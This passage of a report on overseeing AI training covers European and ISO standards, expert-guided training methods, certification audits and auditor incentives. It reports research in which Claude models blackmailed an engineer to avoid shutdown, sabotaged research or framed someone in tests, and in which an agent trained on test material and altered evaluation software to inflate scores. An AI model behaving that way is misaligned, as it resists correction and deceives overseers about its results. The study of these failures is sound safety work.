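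"Validation" has two meanings here that people are likely to confuse. Engineers regularly run a network on a separate set of "validation data" to adjust how it learns, and the AI Act uses that term in the same way. In EN 18286, validation means confirming that the requirements are adequate for the system's intended purpose and that the system meets them. The draft warns that the two meanings are not directly related. Checking that the loss falls on the validation scans is useful, but it does not establish that the detector is fit for use in a hospital.

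Signatories to the Code must run lighter evaluations during development at points they define themselves, for example by time or by computation used. A company could schedule one after every $10^{25}$ operations, so a training run of $5 \times 10^{25}$ operations would include four checks before the end. If a check showed that the model was unexpectedly good at finding security flaws, the company could strengthen its safeguards before the model improved further.

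The standard of testing differs too. Signatories to the Code must generally use methods at the forefront of research and practice. CEN-CENELEC's risk management draft defines "state of the art" as currently and generally accepted good practice, which need not include experimental research. If two laboratories had a promising new test for deceptive behaviour, a signatory to the Code might have to use it, while the provider of a high-risk system could probably wait until the test became common.

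Logs would help an outsider find out what happened during a training run. The logging draft requires an AI system to be able to record events automatically "throughout its life cycle", which, read literally, includes training, because CEN defines the life cycle as starting at inception. But the purposes listed in the draft are identifying risky situations and substantial modifications, monitoring after release, and helping organisations monitor the systems they use. A record of a hospital's software updates fits these purposes much better than a record of why an engineer restarted training from an earlier copy of the network.

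#### Changes

The AI Act's most important rule on changes concerns a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. By definition, it can happen only after the system is on the market or in service.

Suppose an engineer raises $w$ from 1 to 5 halfway through the first training run. This may affect patients more than most later updates will, but it can't be a substantial modification because the detector isn't on sale yet. The provider would have to catch any resulting problem through its design reviews and tests. If the provider made the same change in a new version two years later, it would have to consider whether the detector needed another assessment.

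ISO/IEC 42001, by contrast, requires developers to reassess significant changes during development as well as after release, and its Annex B recommends change control during development. But the developer could treat the engineer's adjustment as routine.

The draft of EN 18286 sensibly lets providers of systems that keep learning after release describe future changes in advance, including the data they will use, the tests they will run and the limits for accepting the results. For example, the provider of a tumour detector might plan to add scans from new machines every three months, and release the retrained detector only if it still misses fewer than 5 per cent of tumours in each group of patients. People make the important decisions once, before the updates begin, and then check that each update follows them.

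#### Release

All of the instruments cover release, and at this stage the AI Act begins to require that individuals be identified. Annex IV requires test reports that the responsible persons have dated and signed. The provider must also draw up a declaration that the system complies with the Act, with the signatory's name and function.

A signature on a test report shows who vouches for the result, but not that this person could have changed anything during training.

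### Does anyone have the power to stop a run?

None of these instruments appears to require a named person with the power to stop a training run. Several come close in different ways.

- Article 14 of the AI Act requires a stop button or similar procedure where appropriate, but for a system in operation. The person who presses it works for the hospital.
- Under ISO/IEC 42001, the managers who approve the risk treatment plan need not do so at any particular stage of training.
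- The draft of EN 18286 requires the provider to give a specific role responsibility for overseeing risk management and approving the measures that control risk. It also requires defined decision-making authority for every system. A company could use these provisions to give its head of safety the power to halt a run, or it could leave that decision with the head of engineering.
- The Code of Practice's ban on developing a model further while its risks are unacceptable could require a company to stop a run, but the duty falls on the company as a whole, and the company judges the risk.

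The draft of EN 18286 also permits a channel for staff to report concerns, and recommends protecting those who use it from reprisals. An engineer could use it to warn management about a training run, but management could still let the run continue.

ISO and IEC are drafting more guidance on oversight in ISO/IEC 42105, listed in DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025). Because the document is guidance, it could recommend that developers name someone with authority to stop training, but it could not require this.

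A rule could help even though a chief executive can already stop any run, because the people who notice a problem are usually several levels below the chief executive. On the 58-day run above, a three-day halt to investigate a strange result adds about 5 per cent to the schedule. If only the executive responsible for the launch date can order that halt, an engineer with an ambiguous result may hesitate to ask for it. Giving the authority to someone outside the research team would help, provided that person saw the results in time and understood them.

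Requiring that someone have the power to stop a training run also has drawbacks. An official who knows little about the model might stop harmless runs, or approve every run to avoid conflict. At a company with six employees, the person with this power would probably be the one who started the run. These are reasons to limit the requirement to the largest models.

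## How can people guide and check training?

A person with the power to stop a training run still needs a way to notice and correct a network that is learning the wrong thing. None of the rules described so far requires a particular technique for this, but researchers have tested several.

Coglianese and Crum give the example of a network that screens chest X-rays for abnormalities. It might classify the images by the timestamp in the corner instead of the patient's chest. This could work well if, say, a hospital took most of its emergency X-rays at night. Tests on scans from the same hospital would not reveal the problem, but the network would fail at a hospital that X-rays its emergency patients in the afternoon.

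Coglianese and Crum suggest preventing this hypothetical failure by recording where radiologists look when they read a scan and using those recordings in training. Developers can add this kind of expert information to the data, the architecture or the loss function.

### Changing the data or the architecture

If someone has noticed the timestamp, the developer can crop it out of every scan, but shortcuts that nobody has noticed are harder to remove. One approach is to blur or black out everything the experts ignored, so that the network has to learn from what remains.

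*GazeRIB* (Kittisut, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eye-tracking recordings of five radiologists and three residents, who had each read the same 80 chest X-rays up to nine times. The researchers blacked out the parts of each image that a reader had not looked at and trained networks on these masked images. They then trained a new final layer on complete X-rays and measured how well the networks graded lung disease in a separate collection of 2,897 images.

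Combining the gaze of three, five or eight readers raised the average F1 score across the four disease grades by 5.3 to 7.5 percentage points. Using one reader's gaze raised it by only 1.9 points on average, which could be due to chance. But the eight readers together supplied 5,685 blacked-out images, while no single reader supplied more than 720, so some of the benefit may have come from the extra images.

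The benefit also depended on the network and the hospital. One of the seven network designs got worse on every measure. The researchers also tested the networks on two outside collections of X-rays without retraining them. This test matters most here because a timestamp shortcut causes errors at new hospitals. They measured the AUC, which is the probability that a network ranks a randomly chosen abnormal scan above a randomly chosen normal one. Combined gaze raised the AUC by 1.9 to 4.2 points on one collection and made no clear difference on the other.

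Blacking out the parts of a chest X-ray that radiologists ignore would usually remove a timestamp. *Seeing Through Experts Eyes* (2026) analysed 41 chest X-rays that five radiologists had each read, and found that the radiologists looked longest at the lungs and heart and less at the edges of the image. However, blacking out the ignored areas would also remove a real abnormality near the edge if the radiologists had missed it.

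A more invasive way to guide training is to change the network's architecture. Coglianese and Crum describe a component that gives some regions of an image more weight than others. Engineers train it using maps of the regions people found important. They have to build the component into the network, so this method may be impractical for a firm that fine-tunes someone else's finished network.

### Adding expert attention to the loss

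A developer can usually change the loss function without redesigning the network. Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2021), in *CYBORG*, did this for a network that distinguishes photographs of real faces from computer-generated ones. Their loss for a single image is

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\lVert h-m\rVert^2 \;-\; \alpha\ln p$$

Here $p$ is the probability the network assigns to the correct class, real or fake, so the last term is an ordinary classification loss. Training uses the average of $L$ over each batch of images.

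The new part is the squared distance between two maps of the image. The human map, $h$, is brightest in the regions that the most people marked as important. The model's map, $m$, is a class activation map, which the software calculates from the network's last layers to estimate which regions contributed most to the network's answer. The setting $\alpha$ determines how much each part counts, and the researchers set it to 0.5 to weight them equally.

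To make the human maps, the researchers showed pairs of faces to 363 people recruited online. Each person chose which face was real or which was fake, and highlighted the regions that supported the choice. They were right 69.2 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent in an earlier experiment that did not ask for highlighting. The researchers kept only the highlighting from correct answers, which left 1,821 images for training.

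They trained four standard networks ten times each, with and without the human maps. They also trained them without the maps on seven times as many images. The test set contained 100,000 real faces and 600,000 fakes from six image generators. One of these, StyleGAN2, had also produced some of the training images, so not all of the generators were new to the networks. The average AUCs for one of the networks, DenseNet-121, were:

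| Generator of the fakes | Ordinary training | Seven times the data | Human maps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ProGAN | 0.580 | 0.601 | 0.702 |
| StyleGAN | 0.563 | 0.629 | 0.645 |
| StyleGAN2 | 0.529 | 0.716 | 0.704 |
| StyleGAN2-ADA | 0.528 | 0.714 | 0.705 |
| StyleGAN3 | 0.489 | 0.581 | 0.614 |
| StarGANv2 | 0.403 | 0.358 | 0.513 |

Guessing would achieve an AUC of 0.5. The human maps improved on ordinary training every time for this network, but not for all four networks. Xception's AUC on ProGAN images fell slightly, from 0.740 to 0.725. Boyd and colleagues conclude that seven times the data could not match the human maps. That is true of their combined results, but the larger dataset did slightly better on two generators.

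The detector improved but was still not good. An AUC of 0.70 means that, shown one real and one fake face, it would tell which was which 70 per cent of the time. The human volunteers did about as well on different images. The experiment is also five years old, and its networks and image generators are older still. It is useful mainly for showing that a modest amount of human information can make up for a shortage of data.

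### When is the less accurate model better?

Suppose the developer of the tumour detector uses a simpler version of this loss:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} + 0.5 \times \text{distance from expert attention}$$

The developer then compares two models.

| | Classification loss | Distance from expert attention | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Model A | 0.30 | 0.40 | $0.30 + 0.5 \times 0.40 = 0.50$ |
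| Model B | 0.34 | 0.10 | $0.34 + 0.5 \times 0.10 = 0.39$ |

Training with this loss favours Model B, although Model A is more accurate on the training scans. This result depends on the weight, which an engineer set at 0.5. If the weight were below $0.04/0.30$, or about 0.13, Model A would have the lower total.

Model B is the better choice if Model A's advantage comes from the timestamp. That advantage will disappear at a hospital with a different schedule, but whatever Model B learned about lungs should still be useful there.

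Adding the extra term is a mistake if Model A has found a real sign of disease that radiologists don't know about. The term then penalises the network for using that sign, so the network misses tumours it would otherwise have found.

The developer cannot distinguish these two cases by the loss alone. It could cover the timestamps and see whether Model A's accuracy drops, or test both models at several new hospitals, using biopsies to establish which patients had tumours. If Model A still performs better, the developer should reduce or remove the weight on expert attention.

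### Teaching a chatbot by comparing its answers

People guide language models mainly by judging their answers or by writing down how they should behave. In the first approach, raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Engineers use these choices to train a second network, called a reward model, to give each answer a score. A common formula for the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

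$$P(\text{A preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores. If A scores one point more than B, the formula predicts that raters will choose it about 73 per cent of the time. Further training then adjusts the chatbot to produce answers that score highly.

Researchers had earlier used comparisons to train programs that play video games and control simulated robots. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) describes trainers who compared clips lasting one or two seconds, and reports that people sometimes needed to give feedback on as little as 1 per cent of a program's actions.

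A reward model trained on human ratings can score outputs that people haven't rated, so a small amount of human judgement can influence a large amount of training. However, its scores may be poor in situations that the raters never considered.

### Which alignment training carries over?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a similar problem. Its safety training for Claude 4 consisted mostly of conversations, but people also used the models as agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. In tests with fictional scenarios, some models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

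Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared ways to fix this. Their main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22 per cent of tests involving blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They fine-tuned it on different sets of examples and measured the size of each set in tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

| Fine-tuning data | Approximate size | Misbehaviour afterwards |
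|---|---:|---:|
| None added | – | 22% |
| An AI resists temptations much like those in the tests | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with better explanations of its reasons | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| A larger set with explanations | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| An AI advises a person who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | 1% |

The first set of examples made little difference, even though every example showed the right behaviour. Adding reasons helped much more. The advice data matched the best result with about 1/28 as much material, even though the user, rather than the AI, faced the dilemma in every conversation.

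Training on advice data also led to better results on a broader automated assessment of the model's behaviour. Training on examples resembling the tests raised test scores without a matching improvement on that assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such examples, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests but still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

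In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on stories about AIs that behave well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written principles for Claude. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. In a separate test, the benefits of training on the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from a score.

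Claude wrote most of the examples. It invented the dilemmas, drafted the advice and rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Leaving out the rewriting raised misbehaviour from about 1 to 19 per cent. People influenced the result by writing the principles, designing the process and choosing the tests.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a set of principles before the usual fine-tuning. They found that two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which principles the earlier documents discussed. Someone who reviewed only the fine-tuning data would therefore miss part of why a model behaves as it does.

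These results come from one company's models and tests, so they may not apply elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues also caution that their tests cannot rule out harmful behaviour in situations they did not try.

### Reviewing data and checkpoints

Reviewing all the data by hand is rarely practical. Assuming three-quarters of a word per token, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 1,500 hours to read 30 million tokens of training examples. Three million tokens would take about 150 hours, which is tedious but possible. Another advantage of small, carefully written datasets is therefore that a person can read all of the data.

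For larger sets of examples, developers can read a sample and use software to screen the rest. Kutasov and colleagues used a language model to remove any example in which the AI gave in to temptation. They also tried selecting examples with the reward model from Claude's ordinary training, which worked even worse. They think the reward model was poor at identifying proper behaviour in these unfamiliar situations.

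Data that pass a safety screening can still produce a misaligned model, even if the screening catches every bad example. Developers therefore also have to test what the model has learned.

People can check a model during training by testing checkpoints, which are saved copies of the unfinished model. Anthropic first assessed alignment during training with the Claude 4 models, and found the blackmail problem among others. A developer that finds a problem can go back to an earlier checkpoint, change the data and resume training.

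Tests of checkpoints are much less informative if the developer also trains on similar examples, because the model may learn to pass the test without behaving better elsewhere, as happened with the resisted temptations. A careful developer keeps some tests from the team that designs the training data, just as the maker of the tumour detector holds back a set of scans for the final measurement.

### When an AI agent runs the training

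AI agents can now do much of this work themselves, including preparing data, fine-tuning another model, testing it and trying again. This changes what human oversight has to accomplish.

In *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,338 attempts by AI agents to improve small language models within ten hours. The agents were good at fixing bugs and adjusting settings. But they changed their basic strategy, such as the training method or data source, in only 74 of 3,557 steps from one training run to the next (2.1 per cent).

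The researchers then tried human review before training. One agent planned to train a model for a mathematics competition on worked examples. The reviewer sent the plan back, told the agent to spend most of its budget on reinforcement learning, and approved the revised version. The agent carried out the new strategy competently but stuck to it just as rigidly, even though its best score came early and most later versions solved nothing.

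Intervening halfway worked better. The researchers took one completed attempt for each of three benchmarks, went back to a checkpoint and told the agent to switch to a strategy they named. The agent had only the time left in the original attempt. For comparison, they asked it to reconsider its strategy without suggesting another.

| Benchmark | Agent's original attempt | Asked to reconsider | Told to switch |
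|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 47.76% | 48.0% | 65.20% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 52.0% | 31.7% | 62.8% |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 0 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 2 of 30 |

The instruction to switch raised the score by 17.44 points on GSM8K and 10.8 on HumanEval. The two-problem difference on AIME is too small to mean much. When only asked to reconsider, the agent kept the same basic approach each time.

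This is encouraging evidence for mid-run checks, but it comes from only three cases. The researchers also chose the checkpoints and the alternative strategies after seeing how the original attempts turned out. A supervisor watching a live run would not know the outcome, and could order a switch that makes things worse.

It is also unclear how much it mattered that the instruction came from a person. In another experiment, Lim and colleagues gave the agent an AI reviewer that could only make suggestions. The agent followed all 22 suggestions for adjusting its current strategy and none of the 21 for changing it. A firm instruction from an AI reviewer might have worked as well as one from a human. If a company's reviewers can only give advice, they may have little effect on the decisions that matter most.

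#### What should people still decide?

In *AI Training Manager*, Rao and Advani (2026) gave a language model the narrower job of monitoring a training run and adjusting settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the parameters. The researchers limited each setting's range and how far it could move at once, and ordinary software rejected any change outside those limits. The language model could not change the network's architecture, the training code or the task, or edit the network's parameters directly.

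The researchers deliberately started training runs with bad settings. In one, a small language model was memorising its training stories. With the AI manager's adjustments, its final loss on unseen stories was 54.3 per cent lower than in the same run without a manager. In a simulated robot reaching task, the share of attempts that succeeded safely rose from 0.413 to 0.705 when the starting settings were too cautious, and from 0.121 to 0.764 when they were too aggressive.

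Rao and Advani compared the AI manager only with leaving the bad settings unchanged. Their results, from three runs per condition, show that an AI can rescue a badly configured run within fixed limits, but not that it does so better than an engineer or an existing automatic method.

The limits need some thought. Rao and Advani let their manager adjust the weights of different parts of a loss, but not change the task. For the tumour detector, these weights include $w$, which applies to missed tumours. Changing $w$ from 5 to 2 could lead to more missed tumours, even though it might look like a technical adjustment. A developer could let an AI manager control the learning rate and leave $w$ to people.

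People should also control the final test. In preliminary attempts with Claude Fable 5, a newer agent, Lim and colleagues found that the agent had sometimes trained a model on test material or modified the official evaluation software. Both practices raised the reported scores without improving the model. A supervisor who saw only those scores would have approved the wrong model, so the agent should not have access to the test questions or the program that marks the answers.

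### The limits of human supervision

Expert time is the most obvious limit. The eye-tracking experiment used 5,685 readings of just 80 X-rays, which would take about 95 hours at one minute per reading. Coglianese and Crum note that nobody knows how many annotations a network needs, and that annotations do not always help. They recommend considering expert guidance especially where safety or rights are at stake, where experts know something the data do not show, or where data are scarce.

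**Experts also make mistakes**, and a network trained on their judgement can repeat them. Coglianese and Crum point out that it may then be hard to tell whether an error came from the radiologist or the network. Boyd and colleagues could discard the highlighting from wrong answers because they knew which faces were fake, but hospitals often have no known correct answers to check against. The X-rays in the GazeRIB experiment came with severity grades from several doctors. The scale had only four grades, and the doctors agreed to within one grade on 77 per cent of studies. Using several doctors helps with individual mistakes but not with mistakes they all share.

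**Explanations of a network's behaviour can mislead.** Coglianese and Crum cite research in which simple changes to how software prepares an image distorted the map of important regions. Human-guided training can add to the problem, because a loss like CYBORG's rewards a network for producing a map that resembles the experts' map. The network could do this and still rely on something else, so covering the timestamp is a better test than looking at the map.

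A language model's account of itself has similar weaknesses. Kutasov and colleagues found that models trained on the constitution answered differently when asked what Claude believed than when asked "what do you think". Claude Opus 4.5 still showed this difference. Developers therefore need to test what a model does as well as ask it about its values.

**Models can also outperform the people supervising them.** Coglianese and Crum warned in 2024 that the expert's ability could limit the network's. They thought such cases were still largely hypothetical, but in 2025 they cited cancer-screening systems that find tumours well-trained radiologists miss. They suggest that information such as people's reaction times might still help when people's judgements no longer do.

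A program can become better at a task than the people who train it, because judging a performance can be easier than giving one. Zhang and colleagues describe a program that learned a game entirely from people's feedback and came to play it better than those people, who only had to recognise good play.

This argument works only if people can recognise a good result. For the tumour detector, they can often wait for a biopsy, which shows whether the network was right even when it has surpassed every radiologist. No comparable test exists for a long research plan that its supervisor cannot follow. The supervisor can check parts of the plan, ask another AI to look for errors, or limit how the plan is used until there is more evidence.

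## How are these systems audited, and what does a certificate prove?

Customers and regulators rarely see the checks a developer makes during training, but certification gives them some indirect assurance. An outside firm, called a certification body, audits the developer's management system and issues a certificate if the system meets the standard. ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone, so a developer that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has to hire a certification body.

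### From application to certificate

Bodies that certify management systems of any kind follow the standard ISO/IEC 17021-1. ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025), published in July 2025, adds requirements for auditing AI management systems. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from the Indian board that assesses certification bodies, reproduces most of both standards clause by clause. The maker of the tumour detector would go through the following process.

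1. **Application and scope.** The developer describes its organisation, the scope it wants certified, the work it outsources and any consultants who helped. The certification body must make sure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system.
2. **Planning.** The certification body works out how long the audit will take and chooses a team. It gives the developer the auditors' names in advance, and the developer can object to one of them if it has a valid reason.
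3. **Document review (stage 1).** Auditors read the AI policy, the risk assessment, the Statement of Applicability and other required documents. They tell the developer about any weaknesses, which it can fix before the next stage.
4. **Main audit (stage 2).** Auditors interview staff, watch them work and examine records, to find out whether the developer follows its own policies and procedures. They can do some of this remotely if they have analysed the risks of doing so.
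5. **Nonconformities.** The auditors record each failure against a specific requirement, with evidence. They may not suggest the cause or the solution. The developer has to analyse the cause itself and propose a correction.
6. **Decision.** Someone who did not carry out the audit decides whether to grant the certificate. The certification body must first verify that the developer has corrected any major nonconformity, but for a minor one it only has to accept the developer's plan.
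7. **Surveillance.** Auditors return at least once a calendar year. They need not repeat the full audit, but they must look at internal audits, complaints, changes and earlier nonconformities.
8. **Renewal.** In the third year, auditors assess the whole system again before the certificate expires.

Auditors examine only a sample of the available information, and they must tell the client that this makes their findings less certain. Suppose the developer retrained its detector 60 times last year and skipped its own test for each make of scanner on six of those occasions. If an auditor picks 5 of the 60 records at random, the probability of missing every lapse is

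$$\frac{\binom{54}{5}}{\binom{60}{5}} \approx 0.58$$

Checking 15 records would reduce this to about 0.16. If the developer chooses which records the auditor sees, neither figure applies.

The certificate must identify the scope and the version of the Statement of Applicability that the auditors used. It must also make clear that it does not authorise product labelling. The developer may mention its certificate in advertising, but it may not put the certification mark on the detector or imply that the detector itself is certified. A separate product certification scheme could certify the detector, and ISO/IEC (2025) would let such a scheme use the management-system certificate to avoid repeating tests.

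A hospital can normally ask the certification body whether a certificate is still valid and what it covers. The audit report is confidential, so the hospital would have to get it from the developer.

### Who checks the certification bodies?

Accreditation is formal recognition, by a body such as NABCB in India or UKAS in the United Kingdom, that a certification body is competent. UKAS accredited BSI, the British standards organisation, as its first certification body for ISO/IEC 42001 after a pilot programme and a detailed assessment, according to BMTA's *BSI achieves first UKAS accreditation for AI management system certification* (2026). A firm can sell certificates without accreditation, so buyers should check who, if anyone, has accredited the issuer.

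ISO/IEC 42006 restricts what else a certification body may sell to its clients, which prevents auditors from judging their own advice. The final draft (ISO/IEC, 2025) prohibits consulting on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk management. A certification body also may not carry out a client's internal audits, even under another name such as "assessment".

The requirements for auditors' experience are less demanding. As NABCB lists them, each auditor needs:

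- education or training equivalent to university level
- at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year of work related to AI
- at least 24 hours of training that covers audits of AI management systems
- at least ten days of auditing, or three management-system audits, in the past five years.

One year of AI-related work may be enough to check whether a hospital keeps proper records of the AI it uses, but it seems too little to judge how a company trained one of the most capable models. The standard partly addresses this by requiring the audit team as a whole to understand the client's technology, including machine learning. The team can also bring in a technical expert, who may advise the auditors but not act as an auditor.

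The certification body must give the audit team enough time. The calculation in the final draft takes into account how many people work on the AI life cycle and adjusts for other factors. Headcount is a sensible starting point for most companies, but a small team of engineers could use AI agents to train hundreds of models, which would give the auditors far more to examine than is usual for a team that size.

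Developers can ask to withhold confidential material such as source code or raw data. The certification body must then decide whether it can audit the system properly without that material. If it cannot, the audit must wait until the two sides agree on access. The certification body can therefore issue a certificate without ever seeing the training data, if it considers the other evidence sufficient.

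### Who assesses high-risk systems under the AI Act?

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not replace the conformity assessment that the EU AI Act requires before a provider puts a high-risk system on the market. Article 43 of the Act specifies who carries out that assessment.

| Type of high-risk system | Who assesses it? |
|---|---|
| Most Annex III uses, such as hiring, education and credit | The provider |
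| Biometrics | The provider or a notified body if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications; otherwise a notified body |
| AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | A notified body where the product law requires one |

A notified body is an organisation that an EU state has designated to carry out these assessments. The tumour detector needs a notified body because it is a medical device, but a program that ranks job applicants does not, even though it could unfairly exclude thousands of people from work.

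A provider that assesses itself must verify that its quality management system complies with Article 17, that the technical documentation shows the AI system meets the Act's requirements, and that it designed and monitors the system as that documentation describes. It then signs the declaration of conformity, and no outside party has to check any of this before the system goes on sale.

Notified bodies have much stronger powers than ISO auditors. They can examine the provider's training and testing data, ask for more tests, and run tests themselves if they are not satisfied. If all other checks prove insufficient, they can also request access to the trained model, including its parameters. But the Act generally lets providers choose their notified body, so these bodies still compete for providers' business.

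Without harmonised standards for the technical requirements, a company selling software that recognises emotions in faces under the Act's high-risk rules would have to use a notified body instead of assessing itself, because the Act treats this as a biometric use. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) assessed such software with a German questionnaire, the Fraunhofer AI Assessment Catalogue, and concluded that the questionnaire was useful preparation but could not establish legal compliance.

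The Act has no conformity assessment for general-purpose models, so even developers of the most capable ones do not need a notified body, and certification is voluntary for these companies.

### What do AI developers' certificates cover?

Several companies hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. Amazon Web Services announced one in November 2024, covering Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe. Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025, and Microsoft obtained one for Microsoft 365 Copilot the same year.

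These announcements differ in how much they reveal about training. Anthropic's announcement mentioned policies for designing, developing and deploying AI systems, which suggests that the certificate covers training to some extent. Amazon's list consists of customer services, including Bedrock, which offers models from several companies, some of which Amazon did not train. Microsoft built Copilot largely on models that OpenAI trained, so an audit of Copilot at Microsoft could examine how Microsoft selected and tested those models, but not how OpenAI trained them.

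Under ISO/IEC 42006, the scope must include all significant processes relevant to the AI system. For a company that trains its own model, training is surely one of them, and a certification body should object if the company tries to leave it out. But the earliest certificates predate ISO/IEC 42006, and the certification body decides which processes are significant.

A customer who wants to know whether a certificate covers training should check that its scope includes "development" or "training", not only "provision" of a service. The Statement of Applicability is also worth requesting because it shows whether the company adopted the controls on data and testing. Even if the scope covers training, auditors may not have examined a particular training run, since they work from samples.

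### An audit of a chest X-ray classifier

Suppose a company sells software that detects lung disease on chest X-rays. Its objective is to detect at least 90 per cent of disease cases, and it tests the software on 400 cases from two hospitals.

| | Cases | Detected | Missed | Detection rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hospital A | 310 | 300 | 10 | 97% |
| Hospital B | 90 | 68 | 22 | 76% |
| Both | 400 | 368 | 32 | 92% |

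Hospital B supplied less than a quarter of the cases but more than two-thirds of the misses. With 90 cases, the true rate there could plausibly be from about 66 to 83 per cent. Even the top of that range is well below 90 per cent, so chance probably doesn't explain the result.

ISO/IEC 42006 requires auditors to determine whether the company has achieved the objectives of its management system. Their findings depend on how the company wrote those objectives and the system's scope.

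If the target applies only to the overall rate, the company has met it. An auditor who reads only the summary will see 92 per cent and move on. One who asks for the results by hospital will notice the problem, but can record a nonconformity only if the company has broken a requirement. It may have done so if its own risk assessment identified differences between hospitals as a risk and nobody treated it. The auditor could also argue that the risk assessment does not adequately reflect the company's activities, which ISO/IEC 42006 directs certification bodies to check. Otherwise, the auditor can only mention the result as an opportunity for improvement.

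The overall rate also depends on the mix of patients. If half the cases had come from each hospital, the same software would have detected about 86 per cent of them, which is below the target. A company could therefore meet its target by testing mostly at hospitals where its software works well.

If the target applies to each hospital, the auditor sees at once that the software missed it at hospital B, but this is not necessarily a nonconformity. If the company noticed the result, withheld the software from hospital B and started looking for the cause, its management system worked. If its procedures forbid release below 90 per cent and it released the software there anyway, the auditor should record a nonconformity.

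If hospital B is outside the certificate's scope, the auditor may see only hospital A's 97 per cent. This could happen if a separate division adapts the software for hospital B's equipment and the company has not included that division. The certificate would be accurate, but the company could not legitimately suggest that it covers the work for hospital B. A manager at hospital B who sees the company's name on a certificate may not realise that this work is excluded.

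### Which failures can an audit find?

Audits are best at finding differences between what a company promised and what it did. A competent auditor can find missing records, skipped tests, staff without the required skills, and unfinished corrections. These failures matter because a company that does not follow its own testing procedure is less likely to notice that its software misses disease.

Auditors are less likely to find a problem that the company never thought to look for, such as a classifier that relies on the timestamp in the corner of an X-ray. An auditor with experience of medical imaging might ask whether the classifier was tested on images from other hospitals, but no clause requires the auditor to ask about timestamps.

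Autischer and colleagues conclude from the emotion-recognition case that technical testing can expose reliability faults that a review of documents would miss. They found too little information about race, age and other characteristics in the data to assess whether the original model was fair. When they tested the software while improving it, they found further problems with its documentation, test procedures and consistency of performance. Their study covers only two of the catalogue's six dimensions and one small system, which they had rebuilt themselves. Still, their general point is hard to dispute, because documents can only include results from tests that someone has run.

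An ISO/IEC 42001 audit does not require the auditors to run the model. They could ask the company to repeat a test while they watch, to check that the recorded result is genuine, but it is not their job to judge whether a result such as 90 per cent is high enough. The audit is also not a legal compliance audit, according to a note in ISO/IEC 17021-1.

A false record is harder to detect than a missing one. Auditors who suspect fraud can check records against invoices, computer logs and staff interviews, but how thoroughly they do so depends partly on who pays them.

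### Auditors paid by the firms they audit

Companies choose and pay their certification bodies, and can hire a different one next time. A certification body that finds many problems may therefore lose clients to one known for leniency. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires certification bodies to show that commercial pressure does not compromise their work, but it still allows the companies they audit to choose and pay them.

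#### An experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether the arrangement matters comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required highly polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measured emissions three times a year and reported to the regulator. The written rules were strict. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and fresh approval every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify an auditor who filed false reports.

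Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their sample contained 473 plants. They randomly assigned 233 to the new system for two years and left the other 240 to hire auditors as usual. The new system changed four things:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
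- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee, initially 45,000 rupees per audit.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, without warning the plants.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the engineers' earned more, with fees ranging from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

The researchers also sent engineers to take readings at a sample of plants under the old system, and found that its audits were unreliable. For airborne particles, auditors reported 93 per cent of the plants as within the legal limit, but 59 per cent of the engineers' readings were above it. The auditors had put most of their readings just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

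| | Old system | New system |
|---|---:|---:|
| Excess of "compliant" readings in audits over repeat checks, all pollutants | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |
| Particle readings that auditors put just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings that engineers found just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the improvement held when the researchers compared each firm's reports under the two systems. This suggests that the new system's incentives changed what firms reported, and did not simply attract more honest firms.

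Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. The regulator was already fining violators and sometimes cutting off their water and electricity, so plants had good reason to clean up once reports became more accurate.

Plants under the old system paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. At the lower price, many auditors were probably skipping some of the required measurements.

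The experiment covered one heavily industrial state more than a decade ago, and AI auditors may well be more honest. But it showed that formal qualifications, rotation and the threat of disqualification can all fail to keep auditors honest if the client chooses and pays them. Certification bodies for AI rely on similar rules.

#### PIP breast implants

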